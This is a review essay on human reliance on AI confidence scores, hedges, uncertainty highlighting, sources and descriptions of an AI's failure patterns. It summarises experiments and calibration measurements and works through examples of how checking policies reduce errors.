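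| The AI decides when confident, people decide the rest | The AI's figure | 74.9% |

The best policy scored 2.6 percentage points higher than letting people decide everything while seeing the AI's confidence figure, and 1.6 points higher than using the AI alone. Averaged over all statements, it also cut the time people spent on each from about 45 seconds to 20.

Nearly all of this improvement came from using the confidence scores to decide which statements needed a person. Showing people the AI's figure for the uncertain statements added only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance. This makes sense, because a figure near 50% gives people little reason to choose either answer.

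When people had to judge every statement, AI predictions with a confidence figure raised their accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3%. The comparison group saw no AI predictions, so the experiment doesn't show how much the figure adds to a plain verdict of true or false. Exact percentages worked no better than three levels, which stood for a 24%, 57% or 81% chance that the statement was true.

People could improve on the AI because they made different mistakes. When they worked without its help, their assessments were only weakly correlated with the AI's (0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones). This is probably because they could look things up, which also gave them a better option than guessing when the AI was unsure. In the first stage, they reported using outside sources for 64% of the statements.

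That advantage has shrunk as AI has improved. Agarwal and colleagues used their results to predict the effect of using GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, with web search. Sol alone got 86.4% of the statements right. The best policy would still send people 13.9% of the statements, but this would raise accuracy only to 86.7%. If people decided every case with Sol's confidence figure in view, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. Sol's real accuracy is probably higher, because 12 of the 20 apparent errors that the researchers examined came from incorrect or ambiguous labels in the database.

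### Resisting a confident accusation

People may be especially reluctant to follow a confident prediction when it accuses someone. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), 373 people judged whether ten accounts of events such as car accidents and operations were honest. Participants saw an AI's verdict on a 100-point scale, from confident that the account was a lie to confident that it was honest, and then gave their own verdict on the same scale. The AI was right either 54% or 89% of the time, depending on the group.

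When the AI judged an account to be a lie, people's verdicts were on average 19 points closer to honesty than the AI's, but when it judged an account to be honest, their verdicts were only 5 points closer to lying. The more confident the AI was that an account was a lie, the further people's verdicts were from its own.

The scale partly explains this. Someone who always answers near the middle will be far from a confident verdict and close to an uncertain one. But people had just as much room to disagree with confident verdicts of honesty, and they did not depart measurably further from those as confidence rose. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people assume others are honest by default and worry about the social consequences of a false accusation. Overconfidence may also have contributed, since people who thought they were better than the AI at spotting lies departed further from its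 verdicts.

With the 89% accurate AI, people separated honest accounts from lies with an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.90 for the AI alone, so they would have done better to accept its verdicts. But they had no reason to pay attention to its confidence. The researchers had assigned the confidence levels at random, so the AI was right as often when it was undecided as when it was very confident. The experiment therefore shows that people resist accusations, but not that they would reject an informative confidence score.

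### When an AI repeats the user's mistake

When people and an AI make the same error, the AI's confidence score may add nothing, and the error can do further harm because people may take the agreement as confirmation. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, held quiz tournaments for 23 experienced players. Each team agreed on an answer, saw two AIs' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. Teams were right 42.8% of the time at first and 81.7% after seeing the AIs' answers. But when one AI repeated a team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the team failed to switch to the right answer in 64.5% of cases.

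The confidence scores did little to settle such disagreements. Teams seldom gave them as a reason for changing an answer, and when they did, they were right only 52.3% of the time. Different people had built the 16 AIs in the tournaments, so a score of 90% from one could mean something different from 90% from another. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One AI answered carbon with 93% confidence, and another correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. The team had already chosen nitrogen and kept it, but a team that followed the higher score would have lost the points.

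## Chatbots that say when they are unsure

Much of a chatbot's output is free text, which seldom comes with a single probability that an interface could display. But the text can include a hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but", that weakens the claim after it. Hedges work as case-by-case signals of uncertainty if they appear more often in wrong answers than in right ones.

### Hedged answers to medical questions

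Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people eight hard yes-or-no questions about medicine. Everyone could search the web. One group had no AI. The other three saw answers the researchers had collected from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023, half of them wrong. For one of these three groups, half the answers began with a first-person hedge. For another, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The third saw no hedges.

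People who saw the AI's answers without hedges got 63.9% of the questions right, compared with 74.2% for people without the AI. First-person hedges raised accuracy to 72.8% and reduced agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8%. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects, which could have been due to chance. The two hedged groups didn't differ significantly on either measure, so there is only weak evidence that first-person wording works better.

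The next table shows how often people gave the same answer as the AI. For the group without the AI, it shows how often they reached that answer by themselves.

| What participants saw | Same answer as the AI when it was right | Same answer as the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 35.3% |
| AI, no hedges in any answer | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92.2% | 56.4% |
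| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 48.0% |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 94.8% | 67.2% |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 52.0% |

Over-reliance shrank but did not disappear. Even when the AI hedged a wrong answer, about half of the participants gave that answer, compared with about a third of those who had no AI.

The researchers placed the hedges at random, so the hedges can't have indicated which answers were wrong. They seem to have prompted people to check. People in the first-person group reported doing their own web search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of the others. Searching was a good strategy here, since people who relied on it did better than people who had the AI.

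Random hedges would make people less accurate if the AI were usually right. If it were right 95% of the time and people reacted as the impersonal group did, they would get about 92% of questions right when the AI didn't hedge and 81% when it did, because the hedges would lead them to reject many more right answers than wrong ones. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system again. They rated their willingness at 2.91 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.25 in the group that saw no hedges.

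### What readers think the model knows

A model may have useful information about its own reliability that its answers don't convey to readers. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2024) compared readers' confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. Readers overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanations, and they were worse than the model at telling right answers from wrong ones. Longer explanations made readers more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

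The researchers then tried explanations that expressed different degrees of doubt. When they kept only the ratings of explanations whose wording matched the model's confidence, readers' confidence was much closer to the answers' actual accuracy, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This held for all three models, although readers' confidence was generally still less well calibrated than the models'. The researchers selected these ratings after collecting the results, so the improvement is only an estimate of what matched wording would do. People who used a chatbot with matched wording for weeks might learn that the wording was informative and respond to it more, or they might stop noticing it.

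Matched wording also works only if readers understand the words as intended. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected published ratings of 115 expressions of probability. On average, people took "almost certain" to mean 92%, "very likely" to mean 85% and "likely" to mean 66%. The researchers then fitted a score to each phrase by how well it predicted whether GPT-4o's answers to a set of science questions were right. "Very likely" scored only 0.36 and "likely" scored 0.

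Every score in the published comparison is a multiple of 1/31, which suggests that the scores are ranks or rescaled values, not success rates. GPT-4o's 0.36 for "very likely" therefore doesn't mean that it was right 36% of the time when it used the phrase. The scores do indicate that the model's phrases were not in the order a reader would expect, since "I think" scored 0.71, well above "very likely". GPT-4o is an old model, but nobody can assume that any model's "very likely" means what a person's does without counting how often such answers are right.

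Readers interpret percentages in different ways too. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight regular users of AI, aged 16 to 29, and showed them designs in which a chatbot's answer carried a label such as "85%". Some took the figure to be the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One believed that high confidence meant the system had "double-checked", so she wouldn't need to. Several people switched between meanings during the interview.

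The difference matters for long answers. Suppose an answer makes 20 claims. If 85% is the share of claims that are right, the reader should expect three errors. If 85% is the chance that the whole answer is free of errors, and the claims are independent, each claim has about a 99.2% chance of being right, and the reader should expect an average of 0.16 errors.

### Marks on words and on steps

Designers can try to avoid this ambiguity by marking the doubtful parts of an answer. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three ways of doing this in a study of 192 people, who answered eight medical questions like those Kim and colleagues used. All participants saw the same answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong.

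One group saw words shaded in red, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability as it wrote. Another saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. A third saw a single bar for the whole answer. The last group saw no marks.

| Marks | Gave the AI's answer when it was right | Gave the AI's answer when it was wrong | Right answers overall |
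|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| On words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |
| On reasoning steps | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| On the whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |

People who saw the marks on words agreed with the AI more often, although the marks were meant to encourage caution. They accepted about six percentage points more of both its right answers and its wrong ones, so the marks did not help them tell the two apart. None of the three kinds of mark measurably changed accuracy.

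Marks on reasoning steps had a different effect. People who saw them clicked on a source link for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% of those who saw no marks, and searched the web for 25% instead of 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that a clear breakdown of the argument let people judge it without looking elsewhere. If so, people relied on the model's account of its own reliability instead of independent evidence. But those who saw marks still searched about twice as often when the AI was wrong (34%) as when it was right (16%), while people without marks showed no measurable difference.

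The drop in checking also did not visibly reduce accuracy, perhaps because checking was hard. One participant reported verifying carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half of the questions right. Discouraging searches could reduce accuracy on questions that a search can quickly settle.

By contrast, highlighting words reduced agreement with the advice in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, the experiment that also tested a reminder to verify. On its law-school questions, the share of wrong advice that people followed fell from 56% to 38%, but the share of right advice they followed also fell, from 66% to 52%. The drop for right advice was not statistically significant, and neither was the improvement in how selective people were. When people estimated the contents of jars, the share who fully adopted an estimate better than their own fell from 47% to 30%. People who saw the highlighting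 also rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful. On the law-school questions, their confidence rose more after wrong decisions about the advice than after right ones.

The effects on agreement may conflict because the tasks differed. The law-school participants had already given an answer and could keep it, whereas most of the people answering medical questions had no answer of their own. Both experiments share the weakness that a word's probability depends on how many other words would have fitted, as well as on whether the claim is true. A model may give "usually" and "typically" low probabilities even though either would be correct. It may also give a high probability to every word of a common misconception.

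Readers may need more than confidence marks to check a text well. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) first watched 12 people read long AI-generated texts and point out what seemed doubtful. The readers were suspicious of very precise details and of vague passages, but they often struggled to decide what to highlight. One said, "I was not sure whether I was actually uncertain about this part." The researchers then built a tool that picks out the passages most worth checking, explains what may be wrong with each and suggests what to do about it. In a test with 18 people who had limited time to check a text, participants used their effort better with this tool than with confidence marks alone, and found the work less demanding. The study was small and the researchers were testing their own design, but the result fits earlier evidence that people make better use of a warning when they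 have an easy way to act on it.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Chatbots rarely give an answer alone, and what they add, such as an explanation or sources, influences readers even if it expresses no uncertainty. To measure these effects separately, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions with prepared AI answers. Some answers had an explanation, some three clickable sources, some both and some neither.

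| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The first row looks strange because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, so the false answers seemed more plausible than the true ones. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones.

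Whether explanations are worth having depends on how often the AI is right. In this experiment, where half of the AI's answers were wrong, people given only sources would get 52.6% of the questions right, slightly more than the 51.5% for people given both sources and explanations. If the AI were right 95% of the time and people accepted its answers at the same rates, they would get about 71% right with only sources and 77% with both. Explanations would still make people accept more of the remaining errors, which may be the most serious ones.

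Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When the chatbot's answer was wrong, participants got the question right 37% of the time if they opened a source and 24% of the time if they didn't. Those who opened one may already have been more careful or more doubtful, so reading the sources may not explain the whole gap. The researchers had found that the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. A fabricated source, or a real one that doesn't support the answer, could make a wrong answer more convincing to someone who sees the source but doesn't read it.

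People also noticed when an answer contradicted itself. One explanation included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its population figures, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, put the share at about half. People accepted 70% of wrong answers whose explanations contained a contradiction, compared with 83% of those whose explanations were consistent. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, and the researchers hadn't planted them, so those three questions may have differed in other ways. Still, a contradiction is useful because it can alert readers to a particular error. Editing a model's answers to sound more coherent, without making them more accurate, would remove that clue.

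### Labels and first impressions

The largest experiment on such signals, also by Warren and colleagues, found only small effects. Each of 5,151 people looked at one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or a blood-pressure drug. Half of the answers were wrong, such as advice to water a snake plant every day, which would probably kill it. Depending on the group, the answer came with a confidence label, a percentage, source icons, icons with a sentence about how well the sources agreed, or nothing.

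On average, people rated the accuracy of answers marked as high-confidence at 3.77 out of 5 and answers marked as low-confidence at 3.62. Low-confidence labels such as "30%" should have raised serious doubt, but the average rating was still well above the middle of the scale. Ratings of right and wrong answers differed by an equally small amount.

The researchers then revealed whether the answer was right. After that, the type of indicator no longer had a measurable effect on trust, while the answer's correctness had a very large one. This shouldn't count against the indicators, since people don't need a forecast of whether an answer is right once they know. The first result is more discouraging, but it concerns people's impressions of a conversation that someone else had supposedly had. Participants didn't have to decide whether to take the drug or water the plant, and the experiment did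 not record whether they would have checked the answer.

In a separate survey of 1,000 American AI users, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was unsure about a health question. Yet asking the chatbot about its confidence was among the least common ways of checking an answer. People more often searched online or looked at the sources. This may be sensible, because they can inspect the evidence in a source, whereas relying on a confidence figure means trusting the system's assessment of itself.

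### How well current models judge their own answers

All of these displays depend on how accurately the model can estimate its chance of being right, and measurements from 2026 show that this differs greatly between models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked models to answer questions and state their confidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave an average confidence of about 98% but was right about 82% of the time. The confidence of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 closely matched its accuracy on the ordinary version of the test and was slightly too high when the evidence was buried. Its figures also covered a wider range, while nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's were between 90% and 100%.

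Not every model is overconfident. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) scored models by the squared gap between their stated probability and the actual outcome, so lower scores are better. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.103, and was underconfident on all four types of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. Two models did better than the human tester. Larger models and those that spent more effort on reasoning were generally better calibrated, but newer models were not always better than older ones. A provider therefore can't assume that its chatbot's statements of uncertainty will be as reliable after an upgrade.

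A model's confidence can be informative even on problems that nobody has solved. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra selected 100 open conjectures in a branch of geometry, giving itself at least a 50% chance of settling each one. It then attempted the 87 that remained after an audit. Its stated chances distinguished the conjectures it settled from those it didn't fairly well (AUC 0.714), even though the selection had already removed the problems it considered hardest.

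These studies asked for a number, but in ordinary use a chatbot's developer largely determines whether it mentions doubt at all. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec, a public document, as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Express uncertainty" among the rules in an earlier version. It was a guideline, a kind of default that context can override more easily than it can override the rule against lying. Guo and Wolfe's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (2026) announced tests of how well OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec, which also covers honesty and factual accuracy.

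Developers could test whether such a rule produces useful hedges by comparing how often hedged and unhedged answers are wrong, using the wording that ordinary users see.

### The answers without a hedge

The main risk is that hedging some answers makes people trust the others too much. A reader who often sees "I'm not sure" may assume that the chatbot has no doubts about the answers it states plainly. A confident error would then be more persuasive than if the chatbot had never hedged.

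Readers should trust unhedged answers somewhat more if the hedges are informative, but no more than the remaining error rate justifies, and that rate can be high. With the evidence buried, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers with a stated confidence, and the published figures imply that 26 were wrong. An interface that flagged every answer with a confidence below 90% would have flagged five, four of them wrong. A reader who checked only those five would have missed the 22 errors among the other 118 answers. The absence of a flag would have lowered the chance of an error only from 21% to 19%.

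There is little direct evidence that hedging some answers makes people more likely to accept wrong answers given without a hedge. In the experiment on medical hedges, people who saw impersonal hedges accepted 67.2% of the wrong answers that had no hedge, compared with 67.0% in the group that never saw one. People who saw first-person hedges accepted only 56.4%, so their caution seems to have spread to the unhedged answers. These estimates come from separate statistical models, but neither model showed hedging making unhedged errors more persuasive.

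However, that experiment was poorly suited to detecting the effect. Kim and colleagues hedged half of the answers at random, and participants saw only eight answers. If a chatbot hedged rarely, and usually with good reason, its users would have much better grounds for trusting the answers it did not hedge. Some participants already took confidence as a sign that an answer was right. One wrote, "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct most of the time."

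## Telling people which kinds of question the system gets wrong

A chatbot's hedges are only as reliable as its assessment of its own answers. A provider can avoid relying on that assessment by testing the system and telling users which kinds of question it often gets wrong. Such a failure description is more detailed than one overall error rate but less detailed than a signal for each answer, because every question of the same kind gets the same warning.

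### Fake reviews, satellite images and birds

In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested descriptions of an AI's failures with 225 participants, who each judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, classified satellite images or identified birds. For each task, 25 people worked alone and 25 saw an AI's answers after reading that it was 90% accurate. Another 25 were given the same answers and accuracy figure, but also saw a description next to the kinds of case the AI often got wrong, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

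Each person judged 30 cases. The researchers scripted the AI to be right on 19 of the 20 ordinary cases, 2 of the 5 cases in one weak group and 1 of the 5 in another. Its real accuracy was therefore 73%, below the stated 90%.

| Task | Weak group, AI 40% accurate | Weak group, AI 20% accurate | Gain from AI with descriptions over working alone (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | Under 50 words | More than three exclamation marks | 14 points (6 to 22) |
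| Satellite images | Clouds and glaciers | Meadows and golf courses | No measurable gain |
| Birds | Cactus and house wrens | Red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers | 8 points (0 to 16) |

People who had the AI without descriptions did not do significantly better overall on any task than people working alone. People with descriptions also did not do significantly better overall than people with only the AI and its stated accuracy, which is the most relevant comparison here. With about 25 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

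The description helped most clearly with the woodpeckers. People working alone could tell the two species apart, but people who saw only the AI's answers often accepted its mistakes. People who also saw the description did significantly better than those who saw only the answers.

The descriptions did not measurably help on the other five weak groups. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people judging reviews didn't know what to do when they learned the AI was probably wrong. But these were yes-or-no questions, so reversing the AI's verdict on reviews with many exclamation marks would have given the right answer 80% of the time. The descriptions helped least on the satellite task, probably because people were right about 90% of the time on their own and could spot the AI's errors without help.

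Descriptions may also have encouraged people to rely on the AI where it was strong. On ordinary reviews, people with only the AI beat people working alone by about 14 points, and people who also had descriptions beat those working alone by about 21. The researchers found no significant difference between the two AI groups, but relying on the AI more would have been sensible, since it was right on 95% of the cases without a description. The descriptions also did not measurably lower people's trust in the AI or their willingness to use it again.

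### One error rate split in two

Suppose an AI medical assistant gets 10% of its answers wrong. Common questions make up 80% of its use, and it gets 2% of them wrong. The other 20% are about drug doses, and it gets 42% of those wrong. In 1,000 answers, that makes 16 errors on common questions and 84 on doses. As in the first section, an error costs 100, and a check costs 10 and always finds the error.

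| Policy | Errors caught | Errors missed | Average loss per answer, including checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| Check everything | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| Check 200 answers at random | 20 | 80 | 10 |
| Check the 200 answers about doses | 84 | 16 | 3.6 |

Someone who knows only the overall rate loses an average of 10 per answer, no matter how many answers she checks. If she knows the two separate rates, she can cut that loss by almost two-thirds. The separate rates also help people whose mix of questions differs from the average. A nurse who asks about doses half of the time gets wrong answers 22% of the time, while someone who never asks about doses gets them 2% of the time.

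A good signal for each answer could do even better, because without one the user has to check all 200 dose answers, including the 116 that are right.

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, propose two measures of whether a group of questions is worth warning people about. Coverage is the share of all the system's errors that fall in the group, which is 84% for the dose questions. The error ratio is the group's wrong answers divided by its right ones, here 84 ÷ 116, or 0.72. Both matter because a vague group such as "difficult questions" might cover most of the errors but include so many right answers that the warning is of little use.

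### Failures that people can learn

In a 2019 paper, also called *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues studied why some AI failures are easier to learn than others. Participants watched objects pass along an assembly line while an AI named Marvin judged whether each one was defective. Accepting Marvin's verdict earned them 4 cents if it was right and cost them 16 cents if it was wrong. They could instead press a button that gave the right answer but earned nothing, so accepting paid off on average only when Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. Participants could not judge the objects themselves, so they had to learn where Marvin failed.

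The researchers call the line between the cases an AI gets right and those it gets wrong its error boundary. People earned more when this boundary was simple, for example when Marvin failed only on red squares rather than on both red squares and small circles. They generally did worse when the objects had more visible features, since there were more possible patterns to consider. One participant first learned to reject Marvin's verdicts on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. The participant needed about 45 rounds to work out that Marvin failed on small circles of any colour, which someone could have explained in one sentence.

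People also learned Marvin's errors more easily when the errors were consistent. When all of them fell within one group of objects, the share of people making the best choice rose towards 100% over the game, although the pattern was harder to learn if Marvin was sometimes right within that group. When Marvin was wrong on 85% of the group and 15% of everything else, the share stayed close to 50%. People also had less reason to learn the pattern in this last version. Accepting Marvin's verdict on objects outside the group earned an average of only 1 cent, compared with 4 cents when it made no errors there, so someone who always pressed the button lost little.

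*Navigating AI Errors* (2026) points out that few other studies have compared patterns of error. But the game suggests that providers should look for weaknesses that account for most of the errors and can be described in a few words. In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, the AI had such a weakness, because it misread one type of tissue picture, but the students learned at most its overall error rate.

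People who understand an AI's weakness can sometimes work around it. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a combat game in which researchers had rigged the AIs to fail in particular situations. One failed whenever an enemy was in the bottom-left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. A player who knew this could lure the enemies out of that quarter. Similarly, someone who knows that a chatbot makes mistakes with long tables could give it a few rows at a time.

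### Errors without a pattern

Showing people an AI's errors may not help if the errors have nothing visible in common. In *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024), two of the researchers behind the loan experiment and a colleague asked 234 people to spot fake hotel reviews with an AI's help. Most participants trained on eight reviews between two test rounds of ten. For each training review, they corrected the AI's highlighting of suspicious words, judged whether its verdict was right, and then learned the answer. A control group judged the same eight reviews without this feedback.

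The researchers hoped the training would teach people when to trust the AI, but trained participants' accuracy fell from 67% to 63%. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 28% of the time, down from 34%. They corrected 30% of their wrong first answers when the advice was right, down from 38%, and were no better at keeping their right answers when the advice was wrong.

In training, the AI was wrong on four of the eight reviews, and the researchers had chosen those four at random, so participants could not learn which kinds of review it got wrong. They could learn only an error rate, and the 50% they saw was far too high for the test rounds, where the AI was wrong on two of every ten reviews. By contrast, the people who saw descriptions in the three-task study knew which reviews to doubt and could keep relying on the AI for the rest.

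It is less certain that the training caused the decline. Participants' estimate of the AI's accuracy hardly changed, at about six reviews out of ten both before and after the training. The change between rounds also did not differ significantly among the four groups, including the control group. Sessions lasted 51 minutes on average, so some participants may have been tired.

### Teaching people where a language model fails

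Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, taught people descriptions of an AI's failures before they used it. In one experiment, people looked for traffic lights in blurred road photographs. Everyone read a card giving the AI's overall accuracy, 78%, and its accuracy on several kinds of image. Some then had lessons in which they judged an example, learned whether they and the AI were right, and read a description of similar images. Those who had the lessons were right 82.6% of the time, compared with 77.2% for those who read only the card.

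Part of the card was almost impossible to use. It listed the AI's accuracy as 62% for images with one to four traffic lights and 86% for images with none, but people were trying to find out whether an image had any. A description of when an AI fails has to refer to something users can see before they know the answer.

The lessons had no measurable effect when people answered exam questions with help from GPT-3.5. People got 74.4% right with the lessons and 75.0% without them. Those working without the AI got only 52.8% right, so even people who recognised that the AI would probably get a question wrong may not have known the answer.

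Stringham and colleagues therefore tested whether similar lessons helped people predict the model's failures. Before and after the lessons, they asked 20 people, mainly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, whether they would use the AI for each of the same 20 questions. Eighteen people made better predictions after the lessons. The study had no untaught group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with the questions.

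The lessons also made some predictions worse. Prediction accuracy rose from 13% to 87% for questions on global facts, but fell from 64% to 12% for moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% for machine learning. The researchers found that people seemed to have matched these questions to descriptions that didn't clearly apply.

Users of the medical assistant could make the opposite mistake. A parent who asks whether a feverish child can have more medicine may not realise the question is about doses. If users recognise only 150 of the 200 dose questions, they will miss 37 errors instead of 16. In the three-task study, people didn't have to recognise the weak cases, because the descriptions appeared beside those cases. A chatbot could also show descriptions beside its weak cases if its software reliably sorted questions by type.

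### One assistant, several levels of accuracy

People may need separate accuracy figures for different tasks because they let their experience of one task affect what they expect on another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used one simulated assistant for three tasks in random order. The assistant was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. Its overall accuracy of 60% would have matched its accuracy only on travel planning.

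Each task had ten questions. For each question, people either answered it themselves or let the assistant answer, then learned the right answer and estimated the assistant's chance of being right next time. People who ended one task with an estimate 10 points higher began the next with an estimate about 3 points higher. Within a task, they changed their estimates about half as much as Bayes' rule required. Someone who had just seen the assistant do well on pictures would therefore tend to overestimate its accuracy on grammar questions and be slow to correct that estimate.

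A person who doesn't know how an assistant's abilities are related can reasonably take success at one task as weak evidence about another, so Biswas and colleagues are too strict in treating any carry-over between tasks as irrational. But the carry-over would still mislead people about this assistant. The researchers suggest showing people its reliability on each kind of task, but they did not test this. There is little evidence on language models in general. Blanchard and colleagues consider failure descriptions promising, but they found no study that varied the subject of the questions.

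### Scattered errors and changing models

A general-purpose chatbot's errors may not be concentrated in a few kinds of question. Stringham and colleagues sorted 4,900 school mathematics problems by the skill each one required and looked for skills on which a model was wrong at least a third of the time, excluding one skill as an outlier. GPT-3.5 had five such skills, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. The more capable GPT-4o had only one, which accounted for 11.2%, so a warning about it would not have covered nearly nine-tenths of the errors. Both models are old, and newer ones may have fewer easily named weaknesses.

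Finding the weaknesses is also difficult. The researchers asked software to describe groups of errors they already knew about, and rated the descriptions from 1 to 5. Ratings for the method behind the lessons on exam questions never averaged more than 3.25, and descriptions rated 3 often left out something important. With open-ended requests, it can be hard even to count the errors. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* points out that this is because an answer may be partly right or a matter of opinion.

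Even an accurate description of a model's errors can become harmful when the model changes. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) argues that an update should remain compatible with what users have learned to expect. One measure of compatibility is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version still gets right. Bansal and colleagues report that an update can make a model more accurate but worsen its users' decisions if it introduces errors where they have learned to trust the model.

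Suppose an update cuts the medical assistant's error rate on doses from 42% to 5% but raises it on common questions from 2% to 6%. The overall rate falls from 10% to 5.8%. Users who still follow the old description will check 200 dose answers and catch 10 errors, but they will miss 48 errors on common questions, up from 16 before the update.
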